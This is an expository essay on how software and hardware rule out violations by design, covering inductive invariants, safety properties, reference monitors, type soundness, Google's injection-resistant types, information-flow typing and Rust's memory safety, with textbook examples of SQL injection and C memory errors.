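# How software and hardware rule out violations by design, and whether machine learning systems can

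## What it means to make a violation impossible

Some computing systems have rules that they cannot break. A compiler can reject a program that treats a number as a memory address, and a processor can block any instruction that reaches outside its program's own memory. Engineers ordinarily improve software by finding and fixing mistakes, but these guarantees also cover executions that nobody has tried. They hold only under certain conditions, such as assumptions about the hardware. Engineers have pursued them since at least the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The question now is whether machine learning systems can have such guarantees, since their behaviour comes from training rather than a written design.

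### States, steps and invariants

Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) defines a system's state as the values of its variables. A transition, or step, takes the system from one state to the next, and an execution is the resulting sequence of states. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. It can be short. In Leslie Lamport's chapter in *Software Specification Methods* (2006), it consists of a condition on the first state and a condition that every step must satisfy.

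For example, a bank might have two accounts, A and B, that hold 100 pounds between them. The system's state is the pair of balances (a, b). It starts at (100, 0), and each step moves an amount x from one account to the other. The rule to protect, I, is that a + b = 100 and neither balance is negative.

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. To prove by induction that a condition I is an invariant, we show that every initial state satisfies I and that every step from a state satisfying I leads to another state satisfying I. It follows that I holds after any number of steps. These two finite tasks replace following executions one at a time, which would never end because there are infinitely many executions and each can go on forever.

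The starting state (100, 0) satisfies I. Suppose the bank permits a transfer of x from A only when x is at most a. The new state is (a − x, b + x). Its total is still 100, since the x cancels. The balance a − x cannot be negative, since x was at most a, and b + x cannot be negative, since neither b nor x is negative. The same reasoning covers transfers from B. So no series of transfers, in any order and for any motive, produces an overdraft. Without the guard, the second check fails, because a transfer of 50 from A in state (30, 70) leads to (−20, 120).

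The phrase "adds something to it" is correct only if x is non-negative, and the guard "amount at most balance" doesn't ensure that. If the program stores amounts as signed numbers, a customer with 30 pounds can ask to transfer −80. The request passes the guard because −80 is less than 30, and the state becomes (110, −10). The security firm PortSwigger uses almost exactly this code in *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, and a bug report on the platform Immunefi describes the same flaw in a real financial contract, where an attacker could have drained all the funds. The correct guard is 0 ≤ x ≤ a, and a person who writes out the proof finds the missing condition at the line about b + x.

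Real invariants are usually harder to prove than this one. Suppose the bank cares only that account A never exceeds 100. This rule holds in every reachable state, but the induction fails because the state (90, 50) obeys the rule and a permitted transfer of 50 from B leads to (140, 0). The state (90, 50) can never arise, but the rule "A is at most 100" does not exclude it. The general remedy, which Lamport (2018) describes in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, is to find a stronger condition that holds initially, that every step preserves, and that implies the original rule. Here I meets all three requirements. Lamport remarks that the invariants people care about seldom pass the induction on their own, and that finding the stronger condition is hard even with practice. The method is still in use. Verus, a verification tool for the Rust programming language, requires its user to prove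 that each initial operation establishes the invariant and that each transition preserves it.

The proof also depends on each transfer being a single indivisible step. If the program checks the balance in one step and subtracts in another, the algebra is still correct but no longer describes the program. Two transfers of 60 can both pass the check against a balance of 100 before either subtracts, leaving the account at −20.

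### Bad things and good things

An overdraft has a feature that matters a great deal later on: when it happens, it happens at some particular moment. A safety property is a requirement of this type, that some bad event never occurs, so that any violation shows up in a finite execution. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the formal version. They take a property P to be a set of infinite executions, and write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ. P is a safety property if

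σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

A rule is a safety property if every execution that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, after which nothing can repair the violation. Every invariant is a safety property, and an execution violates it by reaching a state outside the invariant.

A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, such as an answer to every transfer request. No finite part of a run can violate this requirement, because the answer might still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Most of the guarantees that engineers manage to make absolute are safety properties, which even a useless system can satisfy. For example, a bank that refuses all transfers satisfies I.

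### Why clean tests are weaker evidence

Suppose someone instead tests the transfer code with n random requests and sees no violations. If each request independently causes a violation with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate. With 3,000 tests, the bound is about one in a thousand.

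That is a respectable result if future requests come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker's requests do not. Imagine code that fails on exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of a 64-bit amount. A billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting that value, while an attacker who has read the code needs one try. James Anderson's panel made a related complaint about "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system in order to assess it. As Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, put it, a team that fails to get in has shown only that the security of the system is unknown. (No team known to the panel had failed.)

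Fuzzing tests a program by running it on large numbers of generated inputs. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes it as giving a conditional guarantee, as proof does. The condition is that the software in use never reaches a state that the tests did not visit. The paper calls the chance of this condition holding "vanishingly small" for any non-trivial program. Murray and van Oorschot admit that they are relying on intuition here, but it is hard to disagree.

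Checking every case amounts to a proof. If balances are in whole pounds, the two accounts have 101 legal states and 10,302 permitted transfers, including transfers of zero, and a computer can try them all in an instant. But the number of cases grows quickly. Lamport's small model of the bakery algorithm, in which processes take turns, had three processes and ticket numbers up to four, and a complete check of the induction step had to start from about 1.6 × 10¹³ candidate states. He turned to random samples of states, which worked very well for finding errors. On a model of Paxos, a protocol by which computers agree on a value, 6 out of 10 runs found an error within about 17 minutes. But he wrote that a run that finds no error "proves nothing".

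People use the word "guarantee" for three different things. A structural guarantee rules out a violation in every execution, as long as the stated assumptions hold. The guarded transfer has this kind of guarantee. A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance that a violation succeeds. For example, an attacker who must guess a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ per guess. Tested assurance means that tests found no violation in the cases tried.

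The randomness behind the 3/n bound comes from the tester's choice of inputs, so the bound doesn't apply to inputs an attacker chooses. When the defender draws a secret key at random, the attacker can't improve their odds by choosing inputs, though a leaked secret or many attempts can still improve them. If the secret is a four-bit tag, a single guess succeeds one time in sixteen, and an attacker who can make sixteen guesses, each against a newly drawn tag, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

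### What an automatic checker must give up

A person proved the guarded transfer safe, but it would be better to have an automatic checker that accepts safe programs and rejects the rest. A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the rule, and complete if it accepts every program that obeys it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

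No algorithm has both properties and always finishes. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953: no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. In the bank account example, we can take any program Q that has nothing to do with the bank and build a new program that first runs Q and then makes an unguarded transfer of 500. The new program causes an overdraft if and only if Q halts. A perfect overdraft checker would therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

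A guarantee requires soundness, but a sound checker that always returns an answer must reject some harmless programs. For example, a program might search for positive whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³ and make the unguarded transfer only if it finds them. No such numbers exist, so the overdraft never happens, but a checker with no number theory built in has to reject the program. Type checking, the most widely used method of this sort, also rejects some harmless programs, and programmers mostly accept this because they can rewrite a rejected program in a form the checker accepts.

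Rice's theorem limits methods that must work for all programs, but it is still possible to prove a particular program correct. If the program has finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether it is correct, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. For systems with unboundedly many states, *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference* (Schultz, 2022) describes the standard technique as searching for an inductive invariant, as discussed above. With a proof assistant, a person can supply the difficult ideas and have a machine check each step of the argument.

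### The parts that everything else trusts

The proof about the two accounts depends on the processor adding correctly, the compiler translating the guard faithfully, and no other program overwriting the balances. The trusted computing base is the collection of hardware, software and tools whose failure could void a guarantee. It includes the proof checker if a machine checked the proof.

Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof concerns a formal model, and that whether a real machine behaves like the model is an empirical question the proof cannot settle. An evaluator who accepts the proof can examine its assumptions instead of the proved code. That may be a far smaller job, but they note that even experts can struggle to find the assumptions buried in a large model.

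The trusted base should therefore be small, and the best-known explanation of why is in Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972). His panel was concerned with malicious users who have legitimate accounts and can write their own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the user behind it may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. The study equates this last requirement with being capable of proof.

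Anderson applied these demands to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own region of memory, and so acted as a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check switched off. Any code that runs without that check becomes part of the security mechanism. GCOS III and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and test attackers had repeatedly broken in.

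The concept depends on the system having correctly identified its users, on guards and locks protecting the machine, and on the hardware working. Anderson's panel thought hardware faults had little bearing on security apart from a few isolated incidents, but that view is now hard to defend.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfectly built monitor can't enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch one execution of a program and halt it when its next step would break the policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A monitor that halts a run does so after finitely many steps, on the evidence of those steps alone. Since the program might stop at any moment, every partial run that the monitor lets through must itself satisfy the policy. Every forbidden execution must therefore contain a recognisable violation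 within finitely many steps, which is the definition of a safety property.

His running example is a rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". A read moves it to the second state, which has no transition for a send, so an attempt to send then ends the run. The rule is about history, but remembering one bit turns it into an invariant. The rule holds only if the monitor recognises every way the program can send a message, which is hard because there may be many, some of them obscure.

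Such monitors cannot enforce some other policies. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because that is a liveness property. Monitors cannot enforce secrecy itself for a different reason. If a program prints "approved", whether this reveals a secret depends on what the program would have printed had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only the run that took place. It can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as the ban on sending, but this will also block messages that reveal nothing secret. Making a safety rule stricter never allows new violations, though in the extreme case the monitor permits nothing at all.

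The converse does not hold, because these monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Schneider's theorem also covers only monitors that can do nothing but halt the program. Monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. The theorem does not cover compilers and theorem provers either, because they examine a program's text and so can reason about all its executions at once.

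### Capabilities, and the layers beneath an application

The system looks up permission in Anderson's table each time a user tries to do something. A capability instead makes the permission part of the request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. The ticket also grants specific rights to that object. A program that holds only a ticket to deposit money in account B cannot access account A, however badly it misbehaves, because it has no way to express the request.

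The induction from the two accounts also applies here. Suppose that programs start with certain tickets, and that a program may only copy a ticket, reduce its rights, or pass it to another program it can already reach. None of these steps creates authority, so no program ever holds a right that it did not start with or receive from another holder. This argument depends on tickets being unforgeable, which some lower layer has to enforce. Anderson's panel encountered this problem when it examined machines that controlled memory through descriptors, which are hardware records of what a program may reach. The Burroughs 6700 kept some of its descriptors where user programs could access them, and the panel concluded that it would be very difficult to be sure that nobody had altered them.

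The layers have a rough order, starting with the processor, which executes instructions and checks memory accesses against tables. The operating system's kernel, its privileged core, fills in those tables, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. Above the kernel, a programming language and its compiler can ensure that code inside one program uses only the memory it should. The application comes next and has its own rules, such as the guard on transfers. Protocols between machines depend on the software at each end keeping its keys secret.

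A lower layer does not enforce a rule that belongs to a higher one, so even a flawless kernel will run the unguarded transfer. But a guarantee at a higher layer depends on every layer below it. The two-account proof assumed that balances change only through transfers, which holds if the language prevents stray writes. That requires the kernel to keep other programs out and the memory chips to store what the processor wrote. Murray and van Oorschot point to an attack called Rowhammer that breaks the last of these assumptions. By accessing some memory cells repeatedly, a program can change the contents of neighbouring cells that it never wrote to, and one of those cells may hold a balance.

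## Type systems that reject invalid programs

A type is a label, such as "whole number" or "text", for a set of values and the operations that make sense on them. Before a program runs, a type checker works out the type of each part and rejects the program if the types conflict. The simplest checkers guarantee only that a program never applies an operation to the wrong sort of value. But programmers can also define their own types, which can express a wide range of rules.

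### A very small language

Suppose a language has whole numbers, the booleans true and false, addition, comparison and "if". A program is an expression, and running it means simplifying it one step at a time. For example, 2 + 3 becomes 5, and 2 < 3 becomes true. "If true then a else b" becomes a, and "if false then a else b" becomes b. When the condition is a longer expression, the next step simplifies it. The run ends when only a value remains, meaning a number or a boolean.

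The program "if 3 then 1 else 2" has no next step. The condition is already a value, but it is neither true nor false, so neither step for "if" applies. This is a stuck state, which Tatlock (2016) defines as an expression that is not a value and has no next step. A real processor would carry on, and might treat the bits of the 3 as a boolean. In a larger language, it might treat a number as a memory address. Stuck states mark the places in the model where this could happen.

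Three typing rules are enough for this language:

- Every number has type Int, and true and false have type Bool.
- If a and b have type Int, then a + b has type Int and a < b has type Bool.
- If c has type Bool, and a and b have the same type T, then "if c then a else b" has type T.

The checker accepts an expression if the rules give it a type. In "if 2 < 3 then 1 else 2", the second rule gives the condition type Bool and both branches have type Int, so the whole expression has type Int. Only the third rule covers "if", and it requires the condition to have type Bool. In "if 3 then 1 else 2", the condition is 3, which the rules can only give type Int, so the checker rejects the program without running it.

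### Progress and preservation

The remaining step is to prove that no accepted program ever gets stuck, however long it runs. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved this for a small language with functions. A program in that language could fail at run time only by using a non-boolean value as a condition or by trying to apply something that was not a function. He gave each program a mathematical meaning, with a special value called "wrong" for these failures, and showed that a well-typed program never has the meaning "wrong".

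Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, introduced a proof method that follows the program's steps instead. It extends more easily to features such as exceptions and variables that change. The method rests on two properties, which Kavvos, in *Type Safety*, states for an expression e and a type T roughly as follows:

Preservation: if e has type T and e steps to e′, then e′ has type T.

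Progress: if e has type T, then either e is a value or e steps to some e′.

The case of "if" shows how the proofs go. Suppose "if c then a else b" has type T. Only the third rule can give it that type, so c has type Bool and both a and b have type T. For preservation, if c is true or false, the expression steps to a or b, and both have type T. If c itself steps to c′, we may assume that preservation holds for this smaller expression, so c′ has type Bool and the third rule applies again. For progress, c either is a value or can step. If c can step, so can the whole expression. If c is a value, it must be true or false because it has type Bool, so one of the two steps for "if" applies.

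Preservation and progress together give type soundness, by the same induction used for the two bank accounts. The invariant is that the current expression has type T. The checker establishes this for the initial program, and preservation ensures that it stays true after every step. Progress ensures that no expression satisfying the invariant is stuck. A well-typed program therefore either reaches a value or, in a language with loops, runs forever.

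This guarantee is structural but modest. A well-typed program can still compute the wrong answer. For example, a bank transfer of −80 is well typed if amounts are Ints. Most languages also define division by zero as an error with a known effect, such as halting the program, so a program that divides by zero does not count as stuck.

### Putting a program's own rules into its types

A programmer can rule out the transfer of −80 by defining a new type, Amount, and hiding its implementation from the rest of the program. Other code can then turn a number into an Amount only by calling a constructor, a function that rejects negative numbers. If every operation on Amounts keeps them non-negative, no part of the program can hold a negative Amount. To confirm this, a reviewer has to examine only the few lines that define the type, however large the rest of the program is.

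The guard's other condition, that a transfer is at most the balance, is harder to build into Amount because the balance can change between the check and the transfer. The usual solution is to make the account an abstract type too, with a hidden balance and a single operation that checks the balance and subtracts the transfer.

Types can also track what stage an object has reached. A file library might have one type for open files and another for closed files. Its "read" operation accepts only an open file, and its "close" operation takes an open file and returns a closed one. Code that tries to read the closed file then fails to compile. However, the program may still have the old variable, whose type wrongly describes the file as open, so the language has to forbid any further use of that variable. Rust's ownership types can do this, but most type systems can't.

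A refinement type attaches a logical condition to an ordinary type. For example, {v : Int | 0 ≤ v < n} is the type of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, which are the valid positions in a list of length n. If fetching an item requires a position of this type, the compiler rejects any program that might reach past the end of the list.

In the guarded transfer, the balances a and b can have type {v : Int | v ≥ 0}, and the amount x can have type {v : Int | 0 ≤ v ≤ a}. The checker must show that the new balances, a − x and b + x, are also non-negative. It turns each requirement into a logical implication and passes it to an automatic solver, which replaces the earlier proof by hand. If the programmer omits the condition 0 ≤ v from the type of x, the implication for b + x fails and the checker reports an error at that expression.

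The amount in a customer's request arrives as an ordinary Int, so the program has to test it before making the transfer. The checker can then assume the condition holds in the branch where the test succeeds. Solvers handle addition and comparison reliably, but no algorithm can settle every question about products of unknown whole numbers, so solvers fail to prove some true conditions. Some tools also treat numbers as unbounded, so their proofs don't cover a machine on which the 64-bit sum b + x overflows and becomes negative.

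### Keeping untrusted text out of queries and web pages

Google uses abstract types on an unusually large scale to defend against injection attacks. In one such attack, SQL injection, a visitor to a website types text that changes a database query written in the language SQL. Suppose the website looks up a user by joining the text `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '` to whatever the visitor typed, followed by a closing quotation mark. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns this into a query that returns every user.

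Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the same mistake with HTML, the language of web pages. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern give the example of a search page that copies the search term from its web address into the page as HTML. An attacker publishes a link whose search term contains a script. When someone follows the link, the script runs with the site's authority and can read that person's private data.

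The Google engineer Christoph Kern, in a 2024 interview on OpenSSF's open-source security podcast *What's in the SOSS*, traced both problems to functions that take any string and interpret it as code. Every developer has to use such functions correctly every time. For database queries, Google recommends a library with a type called TrustedSqlString, which a program can build only from text fixed in its source code. The program passes the visitor's input separately, as a parameter that the database treats as data whatever characters it contains.

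The HTML version is more complicated. Wang and colleagues manually reviewed the web standards and listed the browser functions that can run text as code, which they call sinks. Google's compilers reject direct use of these sinks. Developers must call replacement functions that accept only six special types, including SafeHtml for page content and SafeUrl for links. The search page program does not compile because it passes the search term, an ordinary string, to a replacement function that requires a SafeHtml.

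The developer has four ways to obtain a SafeHtml. Text written directly in the source code qualifies, because an attacker can't change it. A sanitiser converts any string by removing the parts that could run a script. A template combines fixed HTML with gaps, and escapes whatever goes into each gap so that the browser displays it as plain text. Finally, an unchecked conversion accepts any string and leaves it unchanged, but a security expert must approve each use.

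If the types hold, every value that reaches a sink came from one of these four builders. The ban on raw sinks serves the same purpose as Anderson's requirement that a system always invoke its reference monitor. The builders are the small part that experts must get right.

One of the first Google products to adopt the scheme, with a few tens of front-end engineers, had 10 XSS vulnerabilities of this kind in the year before adoption, 2 during the year of conversion and 1 in the year after, though these are small numbers from a single team. Across the company, XSS's share of serious vulnerability reports from outside researchers fell after the checks became mandatory in 2018. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other security measures may have contributed. But a growing share of the remaining XSS reports came from old code that was exempt from the checks, even though the amount of such code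 was shrinking. A general improvement in web security would presumably have helped old and new code alike, so this pattern is better evidence for the types than the overall decline. On Christoph Kern's Google Research page, the company claims to have "nearly eliminated" XSS and SQL injection.

The guarantee depends on the list of sinks being complete. Browsers have undocumented behaviour, and some guess a file's type from its contents, which can cause them to run data as code. A developer can also write a fixed address in the source code that points to someone else's untrustworthy server. The types don't prevent this, so Google has to rely on other defences.

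### Secret inputs and public outputs

Unlike Schneider's monitors, which observe only one run, a type checker can enforce secrecy because it analyzes the whole program. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) presents a type system that does this. Dorothy Denning had proposed similar checks in the 1970s, but without a satisfactory proof that they worked.

In the simplest version, every variable is either low (public) or high (secret). The obvious leak is "leak := secret", which copies a high variable into a low one. A program can also leak without copying anything:

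if secret is even then leak := 0 else leak := 1

Each assignment here stores a constant, yet afterwards "leak" reveals the last binary digit of the secret. The type system has a rule for each kind of leak. A program may not assign an expression that contains a high variable to a low variable. When the condition of an "if" or a loop contains a high variable, the code under it may assign only to high variables.

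Programs that obey these rules satisfy noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs never changes the public outputs. More exactly, if two runs of such a program start from memories that agree on every low variable, and both runs finish, their final memories also agree on every low variable.

The proof compares the two runs. When the program assigns to a low variable, the new value depends only on low variables, so it is the same in both runs. When a condition contains only low variables, both runs take the same branch. When a condition contains a high variable, the runs may take different branches, but neither branch changes any low variable, so the low variables still have the same values in both runs afterwards.

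The guarantee holds only if both runs finish. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives a program that obeys the rules but loops forever unless the secret is zero, so anyone who can see whether it finishes learns something about the secret. Another of his programs makes the same number of array updates whatever the secret is, but it took twice as long on his server when the secret was zero. This was because it then alternated between two arrays, each big enough to fill the processor's cache, its small fast memory. Smith also shows three threads that each pass the checks but, running at the same time, copy the whole secret into a public variable. Later type systems prevent this with further restrictions.

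Noninterference is also too strict for many useful programs. A login page has to reveal whether a password guess was right, which depends on the secret password. Practical systems therefore allow deliberate releases of information, and someone has to judge whether each release is acceptable. Smith wrote that the approach had seen little practical use despite much research. The idea of labelling data has since returned in designs for AI agents.

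### Where the guarantee ends

Type soundness is a theorem about programs that take only the steps in the language's definition. Most practical languages let programmers get around this restriction, for example with a cast, which is an instruction to treat a value as having a different type. Java checks casts between object types at run time if the compiler can't confirm them, and raises an error when one is wrong. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, doesn't check them at run time. Wang and colleagues show that a developer can use a cast to disguise a browser object, so that the compiler no longer recognises the sink, and then make the page run a script. They rely on code reviewers to notice the odd-looking code. Google's types therefore protect well against honest mistakes but much less well against a malicious developer.

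Foreign code raises a similar problem. When a Java program calls a library written in C, the compiler assumes that the declared types of the library's functions are correct. The C code can write anywhere in the program's memory, including over values whose types the compiler has already checked.

Some languages are unsound on purpose. TypeScript's designers accepted unsoundness to make existing JavaScript easier to convert. Java has an unsound rule that lets an array of strings be used as an array of general objects. Code that receives the array can then try to store a number in it, and the compiler accepts this. Java's runtime system checks each such store and raises an error if the item doesn't fit. The check takes some time, but it turns a potentially stuck state into a defined error. TypeScript has much the same array rule without the check, so the number is stored and any resulting error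 appears later, if at all.

Other holes are accidents. Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, wrote short programs that turn a value of any type into any other type without a cast. The Java version defines a class Constrain with two type parameters and requires the second to be a subtype of the first, so that values of the second type can be used wherever values of the first can. An object of type Constrain<U, X> is evidence that X is a subtype of U. To turn a T into a U, the program declares a variable of type Constrain<U, X> for some unknown X that is a supertype of T. The compiler infers that T is a subtype of X and X is a subtype of U, so it accepts a T as a U.

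With T as Integer and U as String, no such object can exist. But Java has a special value, null, which stands for "no object" and belongs to every object type. The program stores null in the variable, so the compiler lets an Integer pass as a String on the evidence of an object that doesn't exist. When the program runs, Java's virtual machine still performs an implicit cast, which fails and raises an error. Milner saw it as a benefit of type checking that programs no longer need to carry types at run time, but here the remaining run-time check kept the program from using an Integer as a String.

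The flaw had been in both languages since 2004, even though researchers had published many formal models of Java and proved several sound. Those proofs covered simplified versions of the language. One influential model left out null to stay small, and researchers who later added the other features involved did not put null back. Amin and Tate point out that the reasoning about these features would have been valid without null.

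### Rejected programs and extra annotations

Even the tiny language rejects programs that would run without trouble. "If true then 1 else false" always produces 1, but it is rejected because its branches have different types. Milner gives a more realistic case, a function that takes another function f and applies it to both members of a pair. A programmer might want to use it to apply "reverse" to a list of numbers and a list of words. Milner's system rejects this use because it requires both members to have the same type, but it accepts a function that reverses the two lists directly. He wasn't sure how burdensome such restrictions were. The information flow rules reject "leak := secret; leak := 0", even though the second assignment removes the secret from "leak" before the program ends.

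Programmers may also have to write the types. In Milner's system they can often leave them out, because the checker infers them from how the program uses each value. With refinement types they usually have to write more, because they must state the conditions on each function. Loops may also need a strengthened invariant of the kind Lamport described.

At Google, adoption took the most work at the start and little afterwards. The first product's engineers needed about a year to convert their code, and the company exempted old code elsewhere so that it would still compile. Between October 2018 and February 2019, the security team received an average of fewer than eight exemption requests per week, while developers submitted about 10,000 changes involving JavaScript each week. Google already had compulsory code review and a single repository and build system shared by everybody, and Wang and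 colleagues expect adoption to take more work in organisations that lack them.

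## Memory safety enforced by the programming language

The proof about the two accounts assumed that balances change only through transfers. In C, the language of most operating system kernels, one careless line elsewhere in the program can break that assumption. Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only memory allocated to it, within bounds and before freeing it. C leaves this to the programmer, whereas Java and Rust enforce it in different ways.

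### Two kinds of memory error

Suppose a bank's program stores each customer's name next to the balance, and copies in whatever name the customer typed:

```c
struct account { char name[8]; int balance; };

struct account a = { "Ann", 30 };
strcpy(a.name, input);      /* copies until the input ends */
```

This code doesn't check whether the input fits in the 8 bytes set aside for the name. If the customer types ten capital As, the last two are written into the balance. A computer stores "A" as the number 65, so on an ordinary PC the balance becomes 65 × 256 + 65, or 16,705 pounds. No transfer takes place, so the guard on transfers never runs. This is a spatial memory error, an access outside the bounds of an object.

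A temporal memory error is an access at the wrong time, most often after the program has freed the memory:

```c
struct account *p = malloc(sizeof *p);   /* allocate an account */
free(p);                                 /* give the memory back */
char *note = malloc(sizeof *p);          /* may get the same memory */
fgets(note, sizeof *p, stdin);           /* customer types a note */
pay_out(p->balance);                     /* reads the note as a balance */
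```

Every access in this program is within bounds. The mistake is that p still holds the old address, so the customer's note now determines the payment.

A program's memory holds the addresses of code it will run next, and an attacker who overwrites one of these addresses can choose what the program does. An out-of-bounds read can reveal passwords or keys. The C standard classifies such memory errors as undefined behaviour, which means it places no requirements on what the program does afterwards. Any proof that relies on the meaning of the program's text therefore stops applying at the first memory error.

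### Bounds checks and garbage collection

The standard way to prevent spatial errors is to store each array's length with its contents and compare every index against that length. If a Java program tries to read item 12 of a ten-item array, Java raises an error without reading the memory. The comparison takes a little time, but a compiler can leave it out when it can show the index is always in range.

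Languages such as Java prevent temporal errors by giving the program no instruction for freeing memory. Instead, a garbage collector periodically starts from the variables in use, follows every reference from there, and frees whatever it doesn't reach. The program can't hold a reference to anything the collector has freed, because the collector would have followed that reference and kept the object.

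The garbage collector uses processor time and may pause the program, and dead objects take up memory until it next runs. Programmers also lose control over where data sits and when its memory is freed, which is a serious problem for people who write kernels, drivers and firmware. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a trade-off between safety and control that language researchers had long hoped to escape. The collector is also a complicated program, often written in C++, and is part of the trusted computing base.

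### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Rust has no garbage collector. Its compiler works out when each piece of memory can be freed, and rejects programs in which a reference might still be in use at that point. This one does not compile:

```rust
let mut payments = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &payments[0];
payments.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line creates a list that can grow. The second creates a reference to its first item, the third adds an item, and the fourth prints whatever the reference points to.

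Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, here the variable `payments`. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value. Other code can borrow the value through a reference without owning it. A shared reference (`&`) allows only reading, and a mutable reference (`&mut`) also allows writing. At any moment, a value may have any number of shared references or a single mutable one, but not both. A reference's lifetime is the part of the program where it may still be used, and the value must outlast that lifetime.

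In the example, `first` is a shared borrow of the list, and its lifetime runs to the last line. The call to `push` on line 3 needs a mutable borrow of the same list. The language doesn't allow both at once, so the compiler reports an error at `push`. If the program ran and the list were full, `push` would move the list's contents to a larger block of memory and free the old one. `first` would then point to freed memory, as `p` did in the C program.

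If the last two lines are swapped, the program compiles, because the shared borrow ends before `push` begins. If line 3 instead calls `drop(payments)`, which frees the list, the compiler reports a different error, because a program can't give away a value that is still borrowed. If the program drops the list and then prints `payments` itself, the compiler reports a violation of the ownership rule, because `drop` took over the list and the variable no longer owns anything.

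The compiler checks one function at a time, so a function that returns a reference may have to specify where the reference came from. For example, a function that returns the longer of two pieces of text can declare in its signature that both inputs and the result share a lifetime, usually written `'a`. The compiler then lets callers use the result only while both inputs are still alive.

The same rules prevent data races, in which two threads access the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them writes. In an example from Jung and colleagues, one thread builds a list and sends it to another. Sending the list transfers ownership, so the program does not compile if the first thread's code then adds an item to it.

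Like the type checkers above, this checker gives up completeness for soundness. If the list in the example had room for a fourth item, `push` would not move anything. The compiler rejects the code anyway, because the amount of spare room is determined only when the program runs.

### Errors that Rust stops and errors that it allows

In code that uses only Rust's checked features, the compiler prevents use after free, freeing the same memory twice, reading a variable before it has a value, and data races. It can't always prevent out-of-bounds indexing, because an index may come from a user. Rust therefore checks the index at run time and, if it is out of range, panics, which stops the thread. Integer division by zero also causes a panic. An attacker who can trigger a panic may still be able to take a service offline, but can't use an out-of-range index to overwrite other data, such as a balance.

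A memory-safe program can still contain other errors, such as making a transfer of −80. An addition can overflow, which by default causes a panic in test builds of a Rust program but not in release builds. Two threads can each wait forever for a lock that the other holds. A program can also leak memory. If two objects hold reference-counted pointers to each other, neither count reaches zero and the program never frees them. *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues, 2026) states that Rust promises only the absence of undefined behaviour, which rules out memory-safety violations and data races but not leaks or wrong answers.

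### Unsafe blocks

Some necessary programs can't satisfy the borrowing rules. A mutex, for instance, is a lock that lets several threads take turns changing one value, so every thread needs a reference it can write through. The compiler also can't check code that controls hardware or calls a C library. Rust therefore lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`. Inside it they may use raw pointers, which the compiler doesn't track, and call functions whose conditions it can't verify. Most other checks stay on. In *Rust in Android*, an account from Google's Android security work, Vander Stoep (2025) calls it a common misconception that `unsafe` turns most of them off.

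Programmers conventionally hide unsafe blocks inside a library and offer other programmers a safe interface. The library's author promises that no use of the interface from safe code can cause undefined behaviour. The compiler does not check this promise. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* summarises a bug report about a case where the promise was broken. In an unfinished rewrite of the JavaScript tool Bun, safe code could build a text object from a block of bytes, free the block, and then use the object to get a reference to the freed memory.

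Unsafe code is rare in a typical Rust program, but programs depend on many libraries. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found the `unsafe` keyword in fewer than 30% of Rust libraries. It also found that the compiler could not fully check more than half of all the libraries, because they called unsafe code directly or through other libraries. A 2026 talk on the Lean proof assistant's website attributes about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to unsafe code.

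### RustBelt

The standard proof method also fails for unsafe code. Proofs of progress and preservation cover a fixed list of typing rules, one case at a time, and an unsafe library in effect adds a rule to the list. Jung and colleagues wanted a proof that would still hold when new libraries were added.

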